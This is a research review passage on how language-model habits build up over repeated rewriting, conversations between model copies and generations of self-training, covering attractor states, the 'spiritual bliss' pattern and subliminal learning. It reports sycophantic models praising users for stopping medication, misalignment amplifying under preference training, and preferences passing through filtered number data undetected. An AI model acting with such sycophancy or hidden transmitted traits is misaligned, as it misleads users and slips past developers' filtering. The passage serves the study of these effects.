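Ren and colleagues point out that amplification can be useful. If a model only slightly prefers a correct rule to an incorrect one, repeated learning can make it choose the correct rule reliably while its examples stay varied. But if two rules are equally good and the prior slightly favours one, the other may disappear. In that case, they suggest stopping the chain early or adding examples of the less favoured rule by hand. When the prior favours something harmful, they suggest using a filter.

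## Texts rewritten repeatedly by language models

In a transmission chain, a model's habits can build up in a text even though the model never changes. In Frederic Bartlett's original experiments with people, described in *Remembering* (1932), one person read a story and reproduced it from memory, and the next person received that reproduction. According to *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), later research found that people retelling things tend to simplify the content, drop signs of uncertainty, separate claims from their sources and pass on emotional material more readily.

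Acerbi and Stubbersfield applied the method to language models in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). They found that ChatGPT shared several human biases, including biases towards negative or threatening information and towards details that fit gender stereotypes.

People in these chains forget, whereas a model's input contains the whole text, just as the participants in Kirby's example could still see the previous drawing. A model could copy its input word for word, so what changes in a transmission chain should depend heavily on the model's instructions.

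### Six models and three instructions

Perez and colleagues started their chains from ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments, chosen to cover a wide range of toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, each with three different instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Five runs of every combination produced 1,800 chains of 50 generations each.

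One of the texts was an angry message to a former friend, full of insults and quotations. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer still ended the friendship because the other person wouldn't apologize, but did so politely. Under the "take inspiration" instruction, the message turned into a reflection on authentic relationships. Under "continue", it became a tribute to a friend who had died. Each model in the "continue" chains passed on only its continuation, so the original message was gone after one step.

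Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity stayed close to its original distribution under "rephrase" but changed more under the other two instructions. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. In most conditions, the scores kept moving further from those after the first rewrite, especially under the two open-ended instructions.

### Estimating where a chain is heading

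To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's score after 50 generations against the score of its starting text, then fitted a straight line:

final score = a + k × initial score

The slope k is the share of an initial difference that remains after 50 generations. It corresponds to s⁵⁰ in the earlier equation, where s is the share that remains after one. If every further 50 generations follow the same line, the chain settles at the score that the line leaves unchanged:

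position = a/(1 − k)

strength = 1 − k

Suppose the line for positivity has a = 0.3 and k = 0.4. A grim text that starts at −0.8 would reach −0.02 after 50 generations, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 would reach 0.66. Another 50 generations would bring them to 0.29 and 0.56. Both are approaching the attractor at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Its strength of 0.6 means that each generation removes only a little under 2% of the remaining distance.

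By this measure, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Attractors were stronger under the "continue" instruction than under "rephrase", by 0.22 to 0.42 (95% credible interval), and "take inspiration" fell in between. Attractors for toxicity were stronger than those for length by 0.24 to 0.47.

The three instructions differ in more than the freedom they give the model, so Perez and colleagues also varied freedom alone. They asked Llama3-8B to write a text inspired by the previous one, with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom strengthened attraction for every property except length. A higher sampling temperature also strengthened attraction under "rephrase" and "take inspiration", but not under "continue", where the model already had plenty of freedom.

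Fine-tuning moved some attractors. Perez and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. The tuned models' chains moved toward shorter texts that were harder to read. Tuning also made the attractor for toxicity stronger and the one for difficulty weaker. But it hardly moved the attractors for toxicity and positivity, so the preference for polite and cheerful text may come largely from pretraining. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers had already filtered the pretraining data.

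When Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B took turns in the same chain, the chain's attractor often, but not always, lay between the attractors of each model alone. Testing each model separately therefore does not reliably predict how a chain that mixes them will behave.

### Problems with the estimate

A slope below 1 can arise without a repeated pull. Suppose accidents of wording, such as one rude word in an otherwise neutral comment, cause 20% of the variation in the starting scores. The first rewrite replaces these accidents with new ones, and the underlying differences between the texts persist through every later rewrite. The fitted slope would be 0.8, so the method would give an attractor of strength 0.2 at the average starting score. It would predict that the differences shrink to 64% after 100 generations, when they would actually stay at 80%. Choosing texts for their extreme scores, as Perez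 and colleagues did, makes such accidents more likely.

They checked the method by fitting the line to the first 10 generations and comparing its predictions with the texts after 50 generations. By eye, they judged that the scores had moved towards the predicted positions. This supports the predicted direction, but doesn't show whether the differences between texts kept shrinking at the predicted rate. Tracking the average gaps between starting texts after generation 10 would test that.

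Toxicity scores also can't fall below zero. If a model removes a little rudeness in every generation, all texts eventually score zero, so the slope is zero and the estimated attractor has the maximum strength. This makes directed drift that reaches the end of the scale look the same as attraction. The estimate also depends on few texts, because Perez and colleagues chose only five of the 20 for their differences in toxicity.

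The positivity scores in the Llama chains fall into two groups, which makes the estimates for these models hard to interpret. The estimated attractor for Llama3-8B was significantly lower than those for four of the other models. Its texts may settle on a more sober tone, or many of its chains may have become as cheerful as those of the other models while the rest became gloomy. The sentiment scorer may contribute to the split because it adds up ratings for individual words and compresses the total into a fixed range, so long texts tend to score close to one end or the other.

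Some changes are too abrupt for a smooth equation to describe. In a "continue" chain about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players, Mistral-7B's text went from 12 hashtags to 283 in one generation. By generation 45, the text was little more than hashtags. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis, so their length estimates leave out this kind of breakdown.

### Certainty, emotion and facts

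Ghafouri and Ferrara ran longer chains, of 100 steps each, with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received a text and an instruction to share the text's important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains from each starting text.

The best evidence for a shared end point concerns certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "speculative" claims to "mathematical fact". On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4 after repeated rewriting. The gap between the more assertive half and the more cautious half shrank from 3.06 to 0.25, which gives a slope of 0.08 and a strength of 0.92. Accidents of wording could hardly explain such a large reduction. But all ten versions were about the same topic, so the end point may differ for other claims.

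Emotional intensity behaved differently. Five posts announced the same change of job with increasing emotion, and a judge model rated their intensity from 1 to 7:

| Emotion in the original post | Rating at the start | Rating after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All the posts became less emotional, and Ghafouri and Ferrara compare this to a thermostat set to about 2. But the posts didn't converge on a single level within 100 steps. Their final ratings differ widely, and the post that started as the second most emotional ended below the one that started as the second least emotional. Fitting the line of Perez and colleagues to these average ratings gives a slope of 0.46 and an attractor at 0.54, below the bottom of the scale.

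The type of emotion often survived even though its strength declined. In another set of posts, the judge model still recognized anger, anxiety and joy in 89–96% of texts after 100 steps. Hope survived in 32% and disgust in 4%, and most of the posts that had expressed disgust became hopeful. A general bias against negative emotion can't explain this, because anger and anxiety survived better than hope.

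Factual details disappeared quickly and unevenly. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in a 195-word news article about library renovations. On average, fewer than nine remained after 100 steps, and most of the losses occurred in the first 20. The city's name survived in every chain, while hedges, quotations and percentages mostly vanished, many within three steps. The instruction was to give the important parts, so some shortening was to be expected, but losing a hedge can turn a tentative claim into a plain assertion.

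A test closer to the question of values used a text that presented three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data and stated that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained, and 59% of the texts still acknowledged trade-offs. In two other debates, about housing and campus speakers, arguments on both sides survived about equally well, but arguments that people tend to find strong kept 25% of their key points, compared with 14% for weaker ones. The chains narrowed the range of considerations without clearly favouring a side. An agent that acts on such a text could decide differently because some of the reasons are missing.

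Readers may not notice the losses. Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of several reading experiments. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version, who also rated their text as less informative. But readers rated the final versions of the sweetener texts as more credible and more appropriately confident than the originals.

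### Cycles in wording and steady loss of meaning

The wording of a text can keep changing even when its meaning hardly does. Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and found that the sentences tended to alternate between two versions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, called the filibuster in the US Senate a "safeguard" in one round, a "protection" in the next, then a "safeguard" again.

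Wang and colleagues scored how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier by subtracting the average edit distance between them from 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove a two-round cycle. They therefore also compared every round with every other. Versions from even rounds resembled one another, as did versions from odd rounds, and the two groups differed.

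Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. The model is asked for new wording, and one very likely rewording of a sentence is the version it came from. When they told the model to avoid its previous version as well as its current one, it settled into a cycle of three versions. Alternation also appeared in translation, polishing and other tasks where a model can undo its changes.

The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four models or picked a prompt at random in each round. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The cycles were probably stronger than they would be in ordinary use, because the model produced ten candidates in each round and the most probable one went on to the next. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle. In *Mutation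 Without Variation* (2026), models that repeatedly reorganized computer programs similarly alternated between a few variants under some prompts.

Translation chains can lose much more. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrecked a passing car. In the final version, which Llama-3.1-8B produced by translating through Thai, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

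A judge model compared the facts in each version with those in the original. Llama-3.1-8B lost facts more than four times as fast when translating news articles through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. The most facts were lost when Llama and Mistral took turns and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order. Only about 5% of the facts were still correct after 10 rounds, and 4% after 100. Later translations have no access to the original, so a lost fact can return only by chance.

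These chains can level off because almost nothing of the original is left to lose, so leveling off doesn't mean the text is still faithful. Mohamed and colleagues measured only each text's distance from its original, so their results don't show whether different articles became more alike.

Low temperatures and strict prompts reduced the loss of factual accuracy. In translations through French at a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. The standard prompt already included an instruction to preserve all the original meaning, but a more constrained prompt preserved more facts, and a simpler one preserved fewer. These tests used one 8-billion-parameter model and 30 news articles, so they show that such measures can help, but not how well they work in larger models.

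### How much depends on the instruction

Toxicity and expressed certainty came closest to a shared end point, but whether texts grew longer or shorter depended on the model. Place names and some basic emotions persisted through 100 steps. But the instruction can override these patterns. Kaplanski notes that repeated paraphrasing can narrow a text's range of meaning, while repeated negation can widen it.

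Perez, Wang, Mohamed and their colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. In experiments, newer models lose much less information when instructed to be accurate. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed work notes containing 12 invented facts through six steps, instructing the model to reissue the complete note each time. A strong commercial model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, from free prose to structured data. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, preserved 61% to 82%.

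The contrast with Gemini's library article suggests that asking for the important parts causes much of the loss, although the models and texts also differed. There were also only six steps. With free prose, the strong model lost 0.4 percentage points between the first step and the sixth, and at that rate it would lose about 8 points by the hundredth.

The format made a large difference for the small model. When it had to put the facts into a fixed set of labelled fields, only 80% were correct after the first step, but accuracy fell by just 4.7 more points by the sixth. With free prose, accuracy fell by 21.8 points over the same steps. Fixed fields seem to help the next model find each fact, but they don't correct mistakes. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third step, the wrong name was still there three steps later in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format.

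In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times, improving the writing while preserving all technical content. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 revisions. A judge model preferred the final version to both the original and the first revision in all ten cases it examined, and found no loss of technical meaning. These chains may have stopped instead of alternating between versions because an instruction to improve a text, unlike an instruction to paraphrase it, allows the model to leave it unchanged. However, older models tended to alternate even when polishing text.

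Wu and colleagues describe the end state as an equilibrium that the model prefers. But they measured whether each abstract stopped changing, not whether different abstracts became more alike, so each one may have stopped close to where it started. At the default temperature, the average edit levelled off at about 0.7% of the text per revision. If those edits all went in the same direction, they could add up to as much as 70% of the text over 100 revisions. Ten revisions are too few to show whether the edits cancel out.

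Text that has remained stable for 100 steps can still change when the instruction changes. After the last step of their chains, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini to share the text with a human reader instead of another AI agent. This one step reduced the proportion of anxious posts that the judge model classified as anxious from 96% to 27%, and most of the rest had become hopeful. For angry posts, the proportion classified as angry fell from 94% to 59%. A test that repeats the same instruction could therefore miss the step that changes the text most in software agents whose instructions vary from step to step.

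## Conversations between copies of a model

In a rewriting chain, each step receives only the latest version of the text. When two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy receives everything that either has written so far:

message(t+1) = LLM(instructions, message 1, …, message t)

The opening message stays in view and could keep the conversation on course, but it soon becomes one of dozens, and each new one adds another example of whatever style the conversation has taken on. The two copies also react to each other, so a change in one copy's messages can cause a change in the other's.

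### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic described the best-known case in the system card, a report released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It connected two copies of the model and gave them only open-ended prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. Later they thanked each other profusely and moved into spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had emerged without intentional training for it.

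The 90–100% figure refers to talk about consciousness, although at least one later paper applies it to the whole progression. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. The more extreme behaviour varied a lot between transcripts. A spiral emoji appeared in only about a sixth of them, but one contained it 2,725 times.

The pattern also appeared in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. It reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these tests. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended in short Buddhist phrases. But when Anthropic let the two copies stop their open-ended conversations, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the expressions of gratitude and before the spiritual phase. So the spiritual phase seems to depend partly on a set-up that keeps the conversation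 going after the copies would have stopped.

### Which newer models reach it

Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several Claude models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026. The bliss pattern appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Newer models got stuck in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end.

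*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compared seven models from six companies. Each model had five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself, and a judge model sorted each conversation into one of six phases, with the last two counted as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. In one conversation, the Grok copies kept adding new developments to an imaginary court case about a flood, and one GPT-4.1 nano conversation ended with offers to lay out a document.

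The two studies reach different conclusions about Sonnet 4.5, but they also define bliss differently. Anthropic describes long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The judge's last two phases also include quieter endings, such as Sonnet 4.5's lines about peaceful silence. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as bliss, though the prompts also differed.

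The opening message can determine whether a conversation reaches this state. All five of DeepSeek's main conversations opened with "Hello!" and ended in bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept the instructions the same but opened three conversations with an arithmetic problem, and none ended in bliss. If this state is an attractor, its basin doesn't include every starting point.

### Debates on twenty topics

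In free conversation, the models choose the topic. Ko and Geiping, in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, instead fixed the topic and had two models debate it for 20 turns. The 20 topics included school uniforms, animal testing and the death penalty. They instructed one speaker to support the proposal and the other to oppose it. Some debates were between copies of the same model, and others were between different models.

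To compare the debates, the researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar content get similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for each topic, which leaves mainly the differences between models, roles and stages of the conversation. They treated the last message as the debate's endpoint.

The models' debates with themselves began in a shared region and moved apart. To measure how separate their endpoints were, Ko and Geiping calculated

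separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints / average squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their centre

The scores ranged from 1.5 to 4.1, and the paper interprets any score above 1 as separation. That threshold is too low. Suppose endpoints were points on a line, and model A's two debates ended at −1 and 1. Their centre is 0, and their average squared distance from it is 1. If model B's debates end at the same two points, the distances between A's endpoints and B's are 0, 2, 2 and 0, and their squares average 2. The score is therefore 2 even though the regions are identical. If both of B's debates end at 0, the score is 1, the lowest possible value. If they end at 4 and 6, the score is 27.

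The next table gives each model's score and the result of a test closer to the definition of an attractor. If a model's debates were all approaching one state, debates on different topics should become more alike. The last column divides the spread across topics at the end by the spread at the first turn.

| Model | Separation score | Spread at the end / spread at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
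| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

The spread shrank for three models and grew for five. Ko and Geiping also measured how strongly the endpoints cluster by model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.07, so the models' regions overlap heavily.

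The models still differ on average. The published figures imply that the centres of Grok's and Gemini Flash's endpoints are about 0.32 apart. Chance alone would typically put the centres of two sets of 20 debates about 0.14 apart. But Grok's endpoints typically lie 0.56 from their centre, so each model has a recognizable tendency, and the topic also has a large effect on where a particular debate ends.

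This tendency doesn't seem to come from the debate format or from chance. The models also moved into separate regions when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant". Ko and Geiping repeated a selection of debates with three random seeds, and these ended in similar places. However, the messages were still moving away from the original topic at the end of the 20 turns, so some conversations had probably not settled.

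### When different models talk to each other

When two different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. The endpoints of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68% closer, while those of Grok and Gemini Flash were no closer.

Some models moved more than others. For each topic, Ko and Geiping drew a line from the endpoint of a model's debate with itself to the endpoint of its partner's debate with itself, then measured how far along that line the model ended up when the two debated each other. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way on average, the least of any model, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%, the most. Haiku's partner moved further than Haiku in all five of its pairings, and in four of them the difference was too large to be chance. The evidence for GPT-4.1 nano is much weaker because it had only one partner.

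Some of this movement may be due to chance. If Grok's debate with itself about zoos happened to end somewhere unusual, a second debate would probably end closer to Grok's average. Part of that shift would count as movement towards the partner even if the partner had no effect. This would make models with widely scattered endpoints seem easy to influence. But it can't explain the result for Haiku, because Haiku's endpoints are almost as scattered as Grok's.

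The partners also picked up specific habits. A judge model scored how much of each message was commentary on the conversation itself. In Haiku's messages, this share rose from 7% in the first three turns to 48% in the last three, and Haiku's partners made more such comments than when talking to copies of themselves. In one debate about banning phones, Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite praised the question and began making similar remarks. GPT-4o mini, Qwen and Gemini Flash Lite tended most strongly to make their partners more flattering.

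### Style and stated positions

Conversations can become more agreeable in tone without the speakers agreeing about the topic. Across all the debates, the judge's rating of how much each message agreed with the previous one rose from 0.28 to 0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1. Messages also came to contain fewer rebuttals and more positive language.

To track positions separately, Ko and Geiping asked each model after every turn to rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5, with the whole conversation in context. When copies of a model talked in neutral roles, their ratings settled at a different level for each model. Grok was more supportive of the proposals, while Haiku stayed below the midpoint. Neither became steadily more extreme. These levels are hard to interpret as the models' values because they combine topics as different as zoos and corporate tax. A high average may only mean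 that a model tends to favour whatever proposal it is discussing.

In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had started on, though some GPT models that had started as opponents became supporters. Grok remained strongly supportive, even when its messages came to resemble its partner's. Detecting both the shifts in position and the changes in writing style therefore required measuring each separately.

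Free conversation can also change what a model says it believes. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave six models a psychological survey, with and without the transcript of a finished conversation in context. With the transcript, the models described the world as better, safer, more interesting and more alive. In a second survey, several also became more likely to endorse moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious. The open-ended instructions alone produced part of the shift, and adding the conversation made it larger.

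The same transcripts made most of the models less likely to comply with harmful requests. In tests with DeepSeek, a conversation about arithmetic also had this effect, so the spiritual content may have little to do with it.

### Amplification or a trained persona

Scott Alexander argues in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that a slight bias can grow large when a model keeps building on its own output. If each message is 10% warmer than the last, 30 messages multiply the warmth by about 17. This is the case where s is above 1 in the earlier drift equation, so the distance from the reference level grows at each step. The growth must eventually stop, perhaps when the messages contain nothing but praise or emoji.

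Another explanation is that each model returns to a persona from its training. Developers train an assistant to respond to people, and without one it may fall back on whatever character its training reinforced most. A related idea is that an unfamiliar situation makes the model behave like its base model again. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* examines this idea by running the same kind of conversation on Olmo models from different stages of training. Some of them ended up repeating the same two messages exactly, both made up of empty assistant phrases. A return to the base model can't easily explain these loops, because such phrases are typical of assistant training.

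Starting some conversations slightly warm and others slightly cold would help separate the explanations. The cold ones should become colder if the loop amplifies any departure from neutral, but both kinds should end up warm if the model is returning to a warm persona. Another test would be to replace one copy with scripted, emotionally flat replies. This should mostly stop amplification between the speakers, but a return to a persona could continue.

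The existing results suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the debates, five models began with almost the same flattery score, about 0.35 out of 1. By the last three turns, the score had fallen to about 0.15 for Haiku and Grok and risen to about 0.53 for GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen. The same habit can therefore grow in one model and fade in another during conversation.

Training affects which habits grow. In Anthropic's tests for the Mythos Preview system card, consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6. The set-up was the same, so the difference came from the models. The most plausible explanation is that training determines which habits are strong enough to grow, and the exchange between speakers determines how much they grow.

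### Change held in the context

None of these conversations changes a model's weights. The model reads the transcript before each new message, so the change lasts only while the transcript is in its context, the text it can currently see. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined every one of the 42 questions in one of the surveys when its own 60-message conversation was in context, but answered them all when it wasn't.

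Deleting the transcript restores the model's original behaviour, but copying it into another conversation carries over the change. The change can also outlast the transcript if a developer trains a model on that transcript. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest such training as a way to test whether the improvement in safety would persist. Later generations of models might not keep the change. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models to imitate their predecessors' answers, traits mostly faded or stayed constant.

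## Traits passed down through generations of training

When a developer installs a trait in one model and trains each later model on its predecessor's output, the trait can grow, hold steady or fade. Roe and colleagues followed seven traits to find out which happens. The traits were misalignment (confident but harmful advice, mostly about money), misanthropy (contempt for human nature), sycophancy (praise for whatever the user planned to do), hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a gloomy view of Nvidia's stock, and "bliss", a mystical tone much like that of the Claude conversations.

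The experiments used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, each model imitated its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In document training, which is closer to how web text enters pretraining, each model imitated documents that its predecessor had written from a neutral opening line, such as a headline about a science competition. The third method was preference training. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and in most chains every generation restarted from the same initial model.

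Traits rarely grew when models only imitated their predecessors. Of the 270 document chains, 12 met the 15-point standard for amplification described earlier. Five of these were for bliss, five for the view of Nvidia and two for misalignment. A single unusually high score is enough to meet this standard, so lasting growth may be even rarer.

Whether a trait grew often depended on small details of the setup. In one set of supervised chains, "lucky" grew when the first model was seeded with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Misalignment grew in Qwen3-32B when each generation trained on 30 documents, but held steady or faded with 50. Sampling error may explain some of this. If half of a model's outputs show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically differ from that by 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a sample of 1,000.

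Roe and colleagues then repeated supervised settings in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seeded model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 chains, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in only 1 of 170. That last figure probably makes growth look more fragile than it is. Hopelessness barely appeared in the seeded model with 14 examples but passed 80% with 18, so a retrained model often lacked the trait from the start.

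### What "mostly idempotent" means

With enough data, traits lasted. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in longer chains it persisted for at least 20 generations. This is why Roe and colleagues call repeated fine-tuning "mostly idempotent". An operation is idempotent if doing it again changes nothing:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

For example, rounding to the nearest whole number turns 2.3 into 2 and 7.8 into 8, and rounding again changes neither result.

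An idempotent step changes nothing after its first application, so repeating it neither spreads chains apart, as a random walk would, nor brings them together, as attraction to a common point would. After the first rounding, the two numbers stay 6 apart however often the step repeats. In the drift equation, this corresponds to s = 1 with no push and no noise.

Some chains held a trait well above the initial model's level, while others lost it. The step therefore didn't send every model straight to the same level, which would also have been idempotent. The chains that lost the trait are the reason for the word "mostly", because their behavior looks more like attraction towards the initial model, from which every generation restarted.

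Twenty generations are too few to rule out a very slow version of the same pull toward the initial model's level. Suppose a trait starts 80 points above that level and loses 1% of the remaining distance each generation. After 20 generations it would have lost about 15 points, which is the margin Roe and colleagues chose to stay clear of noise in their scores. The theory of iterated learning predicts such slow decay when each generation gets a lot of data. Still, the chains show that a trait can survive 20 rounds of imitation almost intact, which matters whether the trait is a fault or a value the developer wants to keep.

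### When preference training makes a trait grow

The results were very different when Roe and colleagues used preference training and carried the weights forward. They always labeled the latest model's answers as preferred over the initial model's, which imitates a company that keeps updating its model for users who prefer the newest version. "Lucky" and bliss grew in most settings they tried, sometimes until the trait was extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew.

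The training formula helps explain the growth. For each pair of answers, direct preference optimization tries to increase

m = β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference copy. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy. In the continual chains, the reference was the model from the start of the current generation. Because the reference changed with each generation, the formula restrained drift within a generation but not the total drift across the chain.

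If each generation raises a trait by 5 points, ten continual generations can raise it by 50. In a restarted chain, every generation begins at the original level, so the trait stays about 5 points above it. The results roughly matched this pattern. A trait grew in only one restarted setting, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the scores stopped rising after the second generation.

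Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when one model kept training on its own documents without any preference pairs, so carrying the weights forward was not enough on its own to cause growth. The following table compares the four designs.

| | Each generation restarts from the initial model | Each generation continues from the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating documents | growth in 12 of 270 chains | no significant growth |
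| Preference pairs | mostly no growth | growth in most settings for "lucky" and bliss |

"Lucky" also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the initial model, even though neighbouring models early in the chain had almost the same score. A difference too small for the judge to detect was apparently enough to give the training a direction. The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newest answers, which real users would not. Loops in which a judge selects the training data can create a similar push.

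### Growth at the expense of coherence

In most chains where a trait grew, the models also began to write badly. Hopeless models repeated apologies, and misaligned documents shrank to short insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because people would probably notice a useless model.

The safeguard is weaker for some traits. Sycophantic models in the supervised chains remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. In continual preference training, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although the sentences became much shorter by the fourth generation.

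Preference training amplified traits most reliably but gave the least warning, partly because the growth did not begin with a loss of variety. Roe and colleagues estimated how many plausible next tokens the model had at each point in a text. This number rose as the "lucky" trait grew, and it fell only in the runs that lost coherence. The model was expressing the trait in more ways, whereas a collapsing model would have repeated fewer.

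### A preference passed on through numbers

In all these chains, a reader could have seen the trait in the training text. A trait can also pass between models through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the typical experiment. A "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then asked to continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. The training data contains no mentions of cats, so filtering for them would not prevent the transfer.

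In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait of this kind for ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 90 answers that favoured owls. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 number sequences. A filter discarded any output that contained words, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the rest. Each student then generated the numbers used to train the next, and only the three original teachers trained on text about owls.

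To measure the trait in behaviour, they asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. Like Nghiem and colleagues, they also measured how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's along a fixed direction. Here, that was the direction in which owl training had moved the teachers' activations. For each lineage, they calculated it using only the other two lineages' teachers.

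The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation of students mentioned them in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The internal reading fell more slowly. At layer 24 of 28, it was about 75% of the teacher's level after one generation and about 57% after ten. At layer 8, nearer the input, about 47% remained.

Both measures fell the most in the first step, the only one in which the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The losses then became smaller. The reading at layer 24 kept an average of 95.5% of its value per step between the first and fifth generations, and 98.5% between the fifth and tenth.

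It is unclear where this decay would end. Vo and colleagues fitted a power law in which every doubling of the number of generations lowers the reading by about 7%. It predicts that the trait would be at 51% of the teacher's level after 30 generations and 45% after 100. But the drift equation fits the end of the chain about as well, with s = 0.75 and a resting point at 56% of the teacher's level. It gives 58.6%, 58.0% and 57.6% for generations eight to ten, compared with measured values of 58.7%, 58.3% and 57.5%. If the drift equation is right, the trait would hardly fade any further. A chain of 30 generations might be long enough to distinguish between the two.

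### Present inside the model but absent from its answers

All these models trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers. The internal reading was still positive for every question, at 26–29% of the teacher's level, compared with essentially zero in a control chain whose first model had never trained on owls. With a system prompt that described the model as ChatGPT, 3 of 180 answers mentioned owls.

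The most likely explanation is that the students had learned to express the preference only in the setting where they had trained. Their teachers depended less on that setting and still mentioned owls in 75–87% of answers without the system prompt.

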